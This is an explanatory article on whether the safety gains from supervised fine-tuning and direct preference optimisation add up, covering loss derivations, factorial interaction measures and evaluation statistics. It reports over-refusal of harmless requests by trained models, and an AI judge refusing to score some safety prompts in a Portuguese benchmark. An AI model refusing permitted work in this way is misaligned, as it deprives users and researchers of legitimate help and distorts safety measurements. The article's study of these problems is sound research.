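# Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation for safety: do the gains add up?

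## What do supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation do?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two methods of training a language model after pretraining, in which the model learns language and facts from a very large body of text. SFT uses example answers and makes the model more likely to produce them. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Developers use both methods for many purposes, including instruction following, coding and safety. With suitable examples and pairs, a model learns to decline a request for help with a burglary but still help someone who has lost a house key.

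Many developers run the two in sequence. Meta safety-tuned its Llama 3 models with SFT and then DPO, as Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and reports gains at each stage. Its training data mainly target general abilities such as mathematics, coding and conversation, so those gains don't show whether DPO adds to the safety gains from SFT, duplicates them or undoes some of them.

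Some systems also have a self-reflection step, in which the model evaluates its own draft or partial answer and may revise or stop it. This step runs while the model is answering, but developers can also train a model to do it.

### What safety training tries to change

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or part of a word. To write an answer, software draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

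$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model, often called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A model reliably refuses a request because refusals have become the likely continuations, not because the formula contains a rule against harmful answers. Safety training has to make answers that would help someone do harm less likely while keeping good answers to harmless requests likely, even though these often contain the same words.

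The simplest target response is a refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that training towards refusals makes models brittle, because the response then depends on how the request sounds. Their example is a technical question about setting off firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, answered in full when the wording was neutral and refused outright when the wording hinted at bad intent, although the figures requested were the same.

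For GPT-5, the group changed the behaviour it trained the model towards. The SFT examples show a direct answer to harmless requests, a general answer when operational detail would be dangerous, and otherwise a refusal with a reason and a safer suggestion. The group then used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The reward multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, so a dangerous answer gets no reward however useful it is, and a curt refusal gets little. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in post-training research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

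Experiments on safety training mostly measure how often a model gives each kind of answer. The harmful-prompt refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of deliberate attacks, that get a harmful answer. These two rates need not sum to 100%, since a model can also answer a harmful request with safe general advice or gibberish. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

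A low attack success rate means little without the over-refusal rate, because a model that refused every prompt would have an attack success rate of zero. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested released models on harmful prompts translated into dozens of languages, and on harmless versions of those prompts with the dangerous words replaced. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to 0.4% of the translated harmful prompts but refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. For Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the figures were 13.7% and 4.6%.

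The counts also depend on the judge, which is normally another language model. When Neuwinger and colleagues had judges from a different model family rescore a sample, the judges agreed well on over-refusal (Cohen's kappa 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement) but only moderately on attack success (0.40 and 0.46), mainly because the original judge also counted partly compliant answers as harmful. Most of the over-refusal that the original judge attributed to SFT consisted of hedged or partial refusals. Human raters agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels on the prompts but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, which suggests that some of the measured over-refusal was sensible caution. Differences of a few points between studies with different judges are therefore weak evidence, and comparisons under one judge are more reliable.

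### The SFT loss and the data behind it

SFT needs a prompt and one answer worth imitating. Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the example answers low probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The sum runs over the examples. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and training amounts to predicting each next token of the example answer. If the model gives the three tokens of a refusal probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, their product is 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. Raising each probability to 0.95 lowers the loss to about 0.15. In the usual set-up, only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, so the model is not trained to write the harmful prompt.

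The supervised fine-tuning loss has no term for bad answers. They lose probability only because all probabilities must sum to one, and the loss does not determine which of them lose the most.

The content of the examples therefore matters a great deal. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) describe an early and much simplified recipe in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They took 2,000 questions from a public collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot, rewrote them as instructions and had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe responses, most of them refusals. For example, "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide, and the matching response was an apology and a refusal on legal grounds. They then mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these examples into 20,000 ordinary ones and trained small models on each mixture. Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to cut harmful responses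 substantially, with no clear loss on general benchmarks.

With 2,000 examples, the same method made the model respond with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe prompts that only sounded alarming, like "How can I kill weeds?". When Bianchi and colleagues trained on the original questions instead of the rewritten instructions, the models complied more often with harmful instructions. In both cases, the models had learned by imitation to refuse partly based on the form of the prompt.

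Later mixtures are designed to break such links. In the data of Neuwinger and colleagues, refusals of harmful prompts make up about 10.5% of the SFT signal, helpful answers to harmless but similar prompts 16%, and general instructions 73.5%. The group removed every general example whose reply opened with a refusal. It also added about 25,000 short harmless requests, such as "Write..." or "Explain...". Without them, almost all short task requests in the safety data would have been paired with refusals, and a model could have learned to treat brevity as a sign of danger.

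Safety examples are a small minority of the data in general-purpose training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments follow the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 DPO pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets in that mixture, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs. Other data in such a mixture can make a model less safe. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports that Dolci, the open data collection behind Olmo 3, contains several samples that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests, and that results on safety benchmarks worsened during DPO training. A developer can run both stages correctly and still get a less safe model if the data favour unsafe responses.

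### From a reward to the DPO loss

DPO trains a model on preference pairs, each consisting of a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, Pant (2025) used the same dataset for both methods, about 160,000 training examples from a public collection by the AI company Anthropic. Each example has two responses, with the better one marked. Pant kept only the better response for SFT but used both for DPO.

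The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older procedure, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss on the pairs can replace both steps. Their derivation starts from the objective of the older procedure:

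$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward $r$ of the model's answers. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy usually taken just after SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference and is zero when the two are identical. The number $\beta$ (beta) controls the size of the penalty for this difference. A larger value keeps the model closer to the reference, even if that means a lower reward.

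This objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum over the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. That quantity equals the KL divergence between $\pi$ and a certain distribution $\pi^*$, minus a term that does not depend on $\pi$ at all. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so the best model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

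In words, the best model reweights the reference model and favours answers with high reward. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical, so the formula is of little direct use. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

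The next step needs an assumption about how preferences arise. Rafailov and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between two rewards enters. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the awkward term cancels. What remains involves nothing except the two models' probabilities. Putting the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and choosing its weights to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible, gives the DPO loss:

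$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ is the log-ratio of an answer. It is positive if the answer is more likely than under the reference model and negative if it is less likely. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and, partway through training, the preferred answer, a refusal, has a log-ratio of +2, while the rejected answer, which is harmful, has a log-ratio of −3. The refusal is now about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the harmful answer about one twentieth as likely. The scaled margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), about 0.47. The table compares this case with three others.

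| Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | Scaled margin | Loss | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −2 | +1 | −0.3 | 0.85 | 0.57 |

The first row is the start of training, when the model and its reference are identical. The last column comes from the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The effect is stronger for pairs the model still ranks wrongly, as in the last row. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

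If $\beta$ were 0.5 in this example, the log-ratios of +2 and −3 would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of only 0.08. Further training could then reduce the loss very little, so the model would stay nearer to its reference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for a summarisation task. Neuwinger and colleagues also used 0.1.

In the third row both answers have become less likely, yet the loss is the same as in the second, because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers. When the preferred answer becomes less likely even as its lead grows, this is called likelihood displacement. Some developers guard against it by adding a small SFT term on the preferred answer, as Neuwinger and colleagues did. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in which models understand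 one answer in a pair better than the other, which they say contributes to severe overfitting in safety training.

The loss also doesn't require the preferred answer to be safe. If annotators chose the more helpful of two answers, the preferred one may well be the more dangerous. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of about 27,000 training entries in which each answer is also labelled safe or unsafe. It keeps a pair if the preferred answer is safe, swaps the two answers if only the rejected one is safe, and discards the pair if neither is. The same dataset can therefore train quite different behaviour, depending on which judgement defines "preferred".

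### Why SFT usually comes first

One reason to run SFT before DPO is that DPO's formula needs a reference model, which SFT supplies. How well that model matches the preference data also matters. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model that wrote the answers in the pairs. In their dialogue experiment they had no such model because an unknown model had written the answers. They therefore first ran SFT on the preferred answers alone, so that the reference model would at least assign high probability to such text.

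The second reason is that DPO's results depend on the starting model, because its log-ratios measure change relative to that model's probabilities. If a model begins with a one-in-a-million chance of writing a particular kind of refusal, a log-ratio of +2 raises that to about seven in a million, and users will almost never see one. From a starting chance of 10%, the same log-ratio leads to about 74%. The log-ratio contributes the same amount to the loss in both cases. SFT raises the absolute probability of good answers, and DPO can then shift the balance between answers the model already produces.

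This matters even more for on-policy data, which are answers sampled from the model being trained. Such data correct errors the model actually makes, at least at first, but a fixed set of pairs becomes outdated as the model changes during training. A useful pair on a harmful prompt also requires the model to produce both a refusal and a harmful answer. If the model refuses with probability $p$ and otherwise gives a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one of each in three answers is $3p(1-p)$. This is about 3% when $p$ is 1% or 99%, and 75% when $p$ is one half. Sampling therefore yields few useful pairs if the model almost never refuses because it has had too little SFT, or almost always refuses because SFT was very effective.

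Neuwinger and colleagues ran into the latter case. They sampled three answers to each harmful prompt and two to each harmless one from their fine-tuned model, and had a judge model label them all. Roughly 208,000 harmful rows in the training data gave only 5,088 pairs, because on most of the prompts the model never complied. The harmless prompts gave 53,184 pairs, each with a helpful answer as the preferred one and a refusal as the rejected one. (Where the model had not refused of its own accord, the group used a refusal that it had produced under a special instruction.)

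Limited computing resources also shape many of these experiments. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has nearly 16.8 million numbers, LoRA at rank 4, the rank Bianchi and colleagues used, trains two thin matrices with a total of 32,768 numbers. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Taraghi and colleagues found LoRA in 48,007 of the 49,982 lightweight fine-tunes whose settings they could retrieve. LoRA can also complicate comparisons between methods. Pant, working with limited hardware, ran DPO with LoRA for one pass through the data but gave SFT two passes, so a difference between the two models may reflect the amount of training as much as the choice of loss.

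### A supposed division of labour

SFT on refusals lowers the probability of harmful answers, because the probabilities of all answers sum to one. The DPO gradient pushes the preferred answer's probability up as well as the rejected answer's down. The formulas therefore only partly support the common account that SFT shows a model what to say and DPO shows it what to avoid. The account is still plausible, because only DPO has a rejected answer in its loss. Pant describes the two stages similarly, with the model first absorbing safe and helpful patterns from SFT and comparisons then refining its behaviour. As a claim about safety, the account is a hypothesis for experiments to test.

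The preference data can also change which behaviour DPO discourages. In about 91% of the pairs that Neuwinger and colleagues built, the prompt was harmless and the rejected answer was a refusal. Most of the DPO signal in that run therefore discouraged over-refusal, and less than a tenth of it discouraged harmful answers, which SFT had already made rare.

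## What would it mean for their safety gains to add up?

To find out whether the safety gains from SFT and DPO overlap, researchers need to run the same test on four versions of a model: one without safety training, one with SFT only, one with DPO only and one with both. Medical researchers call this a factorial design. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a trial on preventing bowel polyps, in which patients received an omega-3 fatty acid, aspirin, both or neither.

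If $p$ is the attack success rate of each version, the interaction is

$$I = p_{\text{both}} - p_{\text{SFT}} - p_{\text{DPO}} + p_{\text{untrained}}$$

Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, give this formula for two treatments and a yes-or-no outcome. It adds the change from each step alone to the untrained rate, then measures how far the combined result is from that sum. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, to see whether several demands in one prompt damage a model's code more than the sum of their separate effects.

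Suppose the untrained model gives harmful answers to 40% of harmful prompts, SFT alone lowers this to 20%, and DPO alone lowers it to 30%. The steps remove 20 and 10 points, so the additive prediction for both is 10%. If the combined model does score 10%, the interaction is zero and the effects are additive. At 5% the interaction is −5 points and the effects are synergistic. At 18% it is +8 points and they overlap: the combined model is still safer than either of the others, but by less than predicted. At 25% the steps conflict, because the model is now less safe than with SFT alone. (For harmful-prompt refusal, where higher is better, the signs are reversed.)

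The comparison with medicine has a limit. An aspirin tablet is the same whatever else the patient takes, but DPO after SFT uses a different reference model from DPO alone. With on-policy data, the preference pairs differ too. An interaction can therefore arise because SFT changes the DPO step itself, as well as because it changes the model that DPO trains.

### The verdict depends on the scale

In the example, SFT alone halves the rate of harmful answers and DPO alone cuts it by a quarter. If these proportional effects held when the two were combined, the rate would be 40% × 0.5 × 0.75 = 15%, instead of the 10% that the additive calculation predicts. Multiplying odds instead of rates gives 13.8%. The table shows how the additive and proportional scales classify the same results.

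| Attack success rate with both | Interaction, in points | Rate divided by the 15% prediction | Additive scale | Proportional scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −5 | 0.33 | synergy | synergy |
| 10% | 0 | 0.67 | additive | synergy |
| 13% | +3 | 0.87 | overlap | synergy |
| 15% | +5 | 1.00 | overlap | no interaction |
| 18% | +8 | 1.20 | overlap | overlap |
| 25% | +15 | 1.67 | conflict | conflict |

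Looking at individual prompts helps explain the disagreement. Suppose the untrained model answers 40 of 100 harmful prompts harmfully. SFT alone fixes 20 of these, and DPO alone fixes 10. If the two sets don't overlap, 10 failures remain after both steps, as the additive scale predicts. If DPO's 10 are a random draw from the 40, SFT will already have fixed about five of them, and about 15 failures remain. If SFT has already fixed all 10, 20 failures remain and DPO adds nothing. Neither step interferes with the other in any of these cases.

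Full additivity is a demanding standard because it requires the two steps to fix different failures. The additive scale is still useful because it measures how many harmful answers are prevented, which matters most to the people affected. The proportional scale is better for testing whether the steps work independently. Walter and Belo point out that when both steps have an effect, finding no interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

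Conflict is the exception, because no rescaling that keeps the rates in order can turn both changes into improvements. The psychology paper *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that rescaling can remove an interaction only if the lines on its graph do not cross. They cross for the last row of the table, where DPO lowers the untrained model's rate from 40% to 30% but raises the SFT model's rate from 20% to 25%.

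Harmful-answer rates near zero can also make the two steps seem to overlap, because a rate can't fall below zero. If SFT alone brought harmful answers down to 4%, the additive prediction for both steps would be −6%. Even a combined model that never gave a harmful answer would then have an interaction of +6 points. This is a floor effect, and the same problem occurs at the ceiling when refusal rates approach 100%.

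Psychologists have made this mistake. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* reviews experiments on people's tendency to miss a second target shown shortly after a first. Some experiments had found that a harder first target made this tendency stronger, but in all of those, accuracy on the second target had converged near 100%. The apparent interaction was absent where accuracy stayed clear of 100%. Safety tests can avoid this problem by including prompts hard enough that even the combined model sometimes fails.

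### One safety rate is not enough

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) report in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* that one interim version of Manacá-1B, a Brazilian-Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, refused all 16 harmful test prompts but also half of the 34 harmless ones.

The interaction therefore needs calculating for over-refusal as well. Suppose models refuse 50% of harmful prompts without safety training, 75% with SFT, 65% with DPO and 90% with both. The gains are additive. But if over-refusal in the same four models is 5%, 10%, 8% and 40%, the combined model's rate is 27 points above the 13% expected from adding the separate effects. Much of its extra safety may then be a general tendency to refuse. A single score that averages the two rates could hide this. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, instead plot one rate against the other and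 count one model as better than another only if it is at least as good on both rates and better on at least one.

### Missing models and unequal training

Many training pipelines never produce a DPO-only model. Comparing the SFT model with the combined one shows what DPO adds after SFT, which is what a developer who will run SFT anyway needs to know. This comparison can't show whether DPO alone would have achieved most of the total gain.

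There can be good reasons not to test DPO alone. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five training sequences because a single sequence cannot separate a stage's own effect from the effects of earlier stages. All five still begin with SFT, which teaches the models to put an option number where the test expects one. Without that skill, a DPO-only model could fail the test for reasons unrelated to its preferences.

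Studies can also omit the untrained model's score. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to recognise whether two questions mean the same thing. This isn't a safety task, but it shows how the two steps can overlap. SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone 89.46%, and the better of two combined schedules 90.05%. Feng and Yang report no untrained score, so the interaction cannot be calculated exactly. However, if that score was below 79%, adding the separate gains from SFT and DPO would predict an accuracy above 100%. The overlap is unsurprising, because the preferred answer in each DPO pair was the correct label and the rejected answer was the wrong one, so the pairs added almost no information beyond the SFT labels.

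The best combined model in that experiment had also trained for 14 passes through the data (nine of SFT and five of DPO), while the best SFT-only model had trained for nine. A combined model usually gets more training than a model trained with either method alone, and often more data. Extra training can change a model's safety whichever method is used. For example, *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which trains models to refuse only selected kinds of request, reports that longer training could reduce over-refusal while increasing harmful compliance. A fifth model, trained with SFT alone for as long as the two stages combined, would help to separate the effect of DPO from the effect of more training.

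### How many prompts an interaction needs

A test with few prompts measures even a single rate imprecisely. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 50 harmful prompts, the number in Pant's four-model experiment, and a rate of 45%, this is 7 points. An interaction combines four such rates, and their variances add whether the formula adds or subtracts the rates:

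$$\text{SE}(I) = \sqrt{4 \times \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{50}} \approx 0.14$$

The standard error of the interaction is therefore about 14 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends roughly 28 points either way, so an estimated interaction of +20 points would be compatible with no interaction. Each model would have to be tested on about 780 independent prompts to give an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of 10 points.

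Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, assumes that the interaction is half as large as the average effect of one treatment. Its standard error is also twice as large, so the ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter as large, and the sample must be 4² = 16 times as large to make up the difference. Under these conditions, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. Interaction estimates that reach statistical significance are, on average, more than three times the true size.

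Complete overlap is easier to detect than partial overlap. If DPO helps the untrained model but does nothing after SFT, the interaction is twice DPO's average effect, and by Gelman's calculation the same sample size is enough to detect both. Small experiments can sometimes show that a step is redundant, but they can rarely show that two gains add up. A non-significant interaction from 50 prompts is very weak evidence of additivity. Kahan and colleagues recommend reporting the size of an interaction with its confidence interval, which shows how uncertain the estimate is.

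Giving all four models the same prompts reduces the error if the analysis compares the models prompt by prompt. For each prompt, researchers score every model 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, then calculate both − SFT − DPO + untrained. A prompt that all four models answer harmfully gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so its difficulty cancels out. If the scores of any two models correlate at $\rho$ across prompts and the rates are similar, the standard error is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the 14 points to 10, as doubling the number of prompts would.

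Pairing the models' results by prompt helps more when the same prompts are hard for all of them. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions, and pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 to 1.3 points. The paper also warns against testing every pair of models. Four models make six pairs, and in a simulation with no real differences, at least one pair appeared to differ significantly 19% of the time. Choosing the interaction in advance as the single main test avoids this problem.

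Pairing does not remove the randomness in a model's answers. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that changing only the random seed made models switch between refusing and complying on 5–12% of prompts, depending on the model, even at temperature zero, which is meant to make a model always choose its most likely next token. At temperature 1, the range was 12–24%. Averaging several answers per prompt helps, often considerably, because, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), randomness in the answers usually contributes more error than the choice of questions.

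Training is also random. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, one run produced a model that fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests and another produced one that fulfilled 82%. In *Safety for Whom?*, results from two seeds differed by up to 2.3 points in harmful answers and 8 points in over-refusal.

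Testing on more prompts cannot reduce the variation between training seeds. If each of the three trained models has a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, and the runs are independent, the interaction has a standard deviation of about 5 points even with unlimited prompts. Starting the combined model from the SFT-only model's weights removes some of this variation, but the result then applies only to that SFT run. Repeating the whole set of training runs with several seeds is more convincing.

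### When the judge refuses

The interaction can be informative even if an automated judge makes mistakes. If the judge recognises 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others, with the same error rates for all four models, a true interaction of 10 points is measured as 8.5 points, which is too small but has the right sign. Error rates that differ between the models are a bigger problem, because they can create an interaction or hide one.

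Menezes and colleagues found a less obvious fault in the evaluation of Manacá-1B. Their judge, Anthropic's Claude, refused to score two of the six safety prompts in a Portuguese chat benchmark, whatever the answer. The API returned these refusals as normal responses rather than errors, and the software averaged the other four scores without warning. The same fault affected eight of the project's earlier result files. The group corrected the reports to show how many answers the judge scored and how many it refused.

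The same two prompts dropped out for every model, so all the models were still compared on the same four. But four prompts are very few, and the missing two may well have been among the most sensitive. The main safety result came from a separate test with 218 harmful prompts, where a simple rule for recognising refusals classed six answers as failures. A manual check found that four of them were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a real safety failure. This correction lowered the failure rate from 2.8% to 0.46%, a small change in percentage points but a sixfold change on the proportional scale.

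A judge that refuses to score only some answers to a prompt can bias the comparison. If it refuses the most explicit harmful answers, it will remove more failures from the untrained model's results than from the trained models' results, and safety training will look less effective than it is. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none of them when given identical prompts. It warns that such gaps are not random. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of refusals on biology prompts, the definition of refusal changed between the main experiment and a follow-up because of judging failures.

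Researchers can bound the effect of missing scores by calculating the highest and lowest values the interaction could take. If the judge leaves 5% of answers unscored for each of the four models, these two values are 20 points apart.

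## Is a model trained with both safer than with either alone?

Few experiments have tested all four versions of a model (trained with neither method, fine-tuning alone, preference optimisation alone, or both) on safety prompts. In the two largest, the model trained with both was much safer than the one trained with neither, but on the main measure of harm it was no safer than the better of the two single-method models. The second step more often changed other things, such as helpfulness, fluency or over-refusal.

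### Four versions of OPT-350M

Pant addressed the question directly with OPT-350M, a small model from Meta. SFT ran for two passes through Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, and DPO ran for one pass with LoRA. The combined model received all three passes.

Pant tested the models on 50 prompts from the harmlessness part of the collection, all containing the word "kill", "murder" or "rape", and 50 random prompts from the helpfulness part. Each model answered all 100 prompts, using at most 50 tokens per answer and no randomness in choosing them. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project then scored every answer, usually between −10 and +3. Pant set two thresholds by hand after looking through sample answers. An answer to a harmful prompt counted as harmless if it scored −3 or more, and an answer to an ordinary prompt counted as helpful if it scored above −2.

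| Model | Harmless answers | Helpful answers | Mean score, harmful prompts | Mean score, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42% | 22% | −3.60 | −2.89 |
| SFT | 48% | 56% | −3.52 | −1.32 |
| DPO | 36% | 46% | −3.58 | −2.35 |
| Both | 44% | 66% | −3.68 | −1.15 |

The combined model was the most helpful, but the SFT-only model gave harmless answers more often. This contradicts Pant's claim in the abstract that the combined model outperforms the others on all metrics. The combined model does lead on Pant's overall score, the average of the two rates (55% against 52% for SFT), because its helpfulness rate was 10 points higher and its harmlessness rate only 4 points lower.

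The interaction for harmlessness is 44 − 48 − 36 + 42 = +2 points, which is well within the noise given a standard error of about 14. It is positive because DPO lowered harmlessness by 4 points after SFT, compared with 6 points in the untrained model, not because the two steps reinforced each other. The best and worst models differ by only six prompts out of 50, and the combined model's improvement over the untrained one, which Pant reports as 4.76%, is a single prompt.

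For helpfulness, the interaction is 66 − 56 − 46 + 22 = −14 points. If the separate gains had added up fully, 80% of answers would have been helpful instead of 66%. This suggests that the gains overlap, but the standard error is 13 points, so the result is also compatible with full additivity. The only large effect is from SFT alone, which raised helpfulness by 34 points with a standard error of 9.

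The mean scores are another reason not to read much into the harmlessness rates. On harmful prompts, the combined model had the lowest mean of the four, below even the untrained model, although slightly more of its answers passed the threshold of −3. With DPO alone, fewer answers passed but the mean was slightly higher. The models rank differently by pass rate than by mean score, and all four means lie within 0.16 points of each other on a scale about 13 points wide.

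It is also unclear how well the scores measure harm. The reward model predicts general preference, and Pant notes that it gave very low scores to irrelevant or empty answers, which the untrained model sometimes produced. An empty answer isn't harmful, so these scores could make the untrained model look less safe than it was. The 50-token limit could have the opposite effect by cutting an answer off before anything dangerous appears. Pant also found many training pairs in which the preferred answer seemed about as harmful as the rejected one, which may explain why DPO did not make the model safer.

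The DPO loss that Pant prints has no reference model. It compares the raw probabilities of the two answers:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)]\big)$$

In the standard loss, every pair starts with a margin of zero. Without the reference model, a pair with a long preferred answer would start with a large loss because long texts have low probability. Pant trained the models with TRL, a public software library whose DPO trainer uses a reference model by default, so the reference model may be missing only from the written formula.

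The experiment is therefore good evidence that SFT made OPT-350M more helpful, but it gives almost no information about whether the safety gains from SFT and DPO add up.

### Two larger tests

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) made the same four-way comparison with 25,000 test prompts. They wanted to reduce toxic answers in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. Their model was SEA-Lion, a variant of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 for Southeast Asian languages, and they built the prompts from posts on Singaporean internet forums. Half of the prompts were unsafe, and GPT-4o wrote refusals to these. The refusals were the SFT answers and the preferred answers for DPO, and SEA-Lion's own unsafe answers were the rejected ones. The SFT data also included safe prompts with ordinary answers. The DPO data did not, because each safe prompt had only one answer and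 DPO needs two.

An automatic detector classed 50.5% of the untrained model's answers to unsafe prompts as toxic. The rate fell to 9.8% with SFT, 7.4% with DPO and 8.1% with both. The additive prediction, which subtracts both methods' separate reductions from the original rate, is −33.3%. A rate can't be negative, so the gains had to overlap on that scale. The proportional prediction, which assumes each method cuts the rate by the same fraction as it did alone, is 1.4%, but the combined model's rate was almost six times that. SFT had already fixed most of what DPO could fix in this model.

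Most of the remaining toxicity may be detector error. The SFT model refused 98.5% of unsafe prompts, yet the detector marked 9.8% of its answers as toxic. These figures add up to 108.3%, so at least 8.3% of the answers were counted as both refusals and toxic, perhaps because the refusals repeated offensive words. The models rank differently when compared by refusals. The share of unsafe prompts that the model did not refuse fell from 90.7% to 1.5% with SFT, 7.3% with DPO and 0.6% with both.

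By that measure the combined model was the safest, but it refused many more safe prompts than the model trained with SFT alone. Over-refusal was 0.2% in the untrained model, 1.2% with SFT, 69.4% with DPO and 24.0% with both. Out of 12,500 prompts of each kind, adding DPO after SFT produced about 110 more refusals of unsafe prompts and 2,850 more refusals of safe ones. SFT still prevented much of the over-refusal that DPO caused alone, since the rate would have been 70.4% if the separate effects had added up.

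A further experiment suggests that the missing safe prompts were the cause. Lim and colleagues also tried Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from individual answers marked good or bad, so it can use prompts with only one answer. Over-refusal rose to 30.6% when KTO, applied after SFT, used only unsafe prompts, but was 1.0% when it also used safe prompts.

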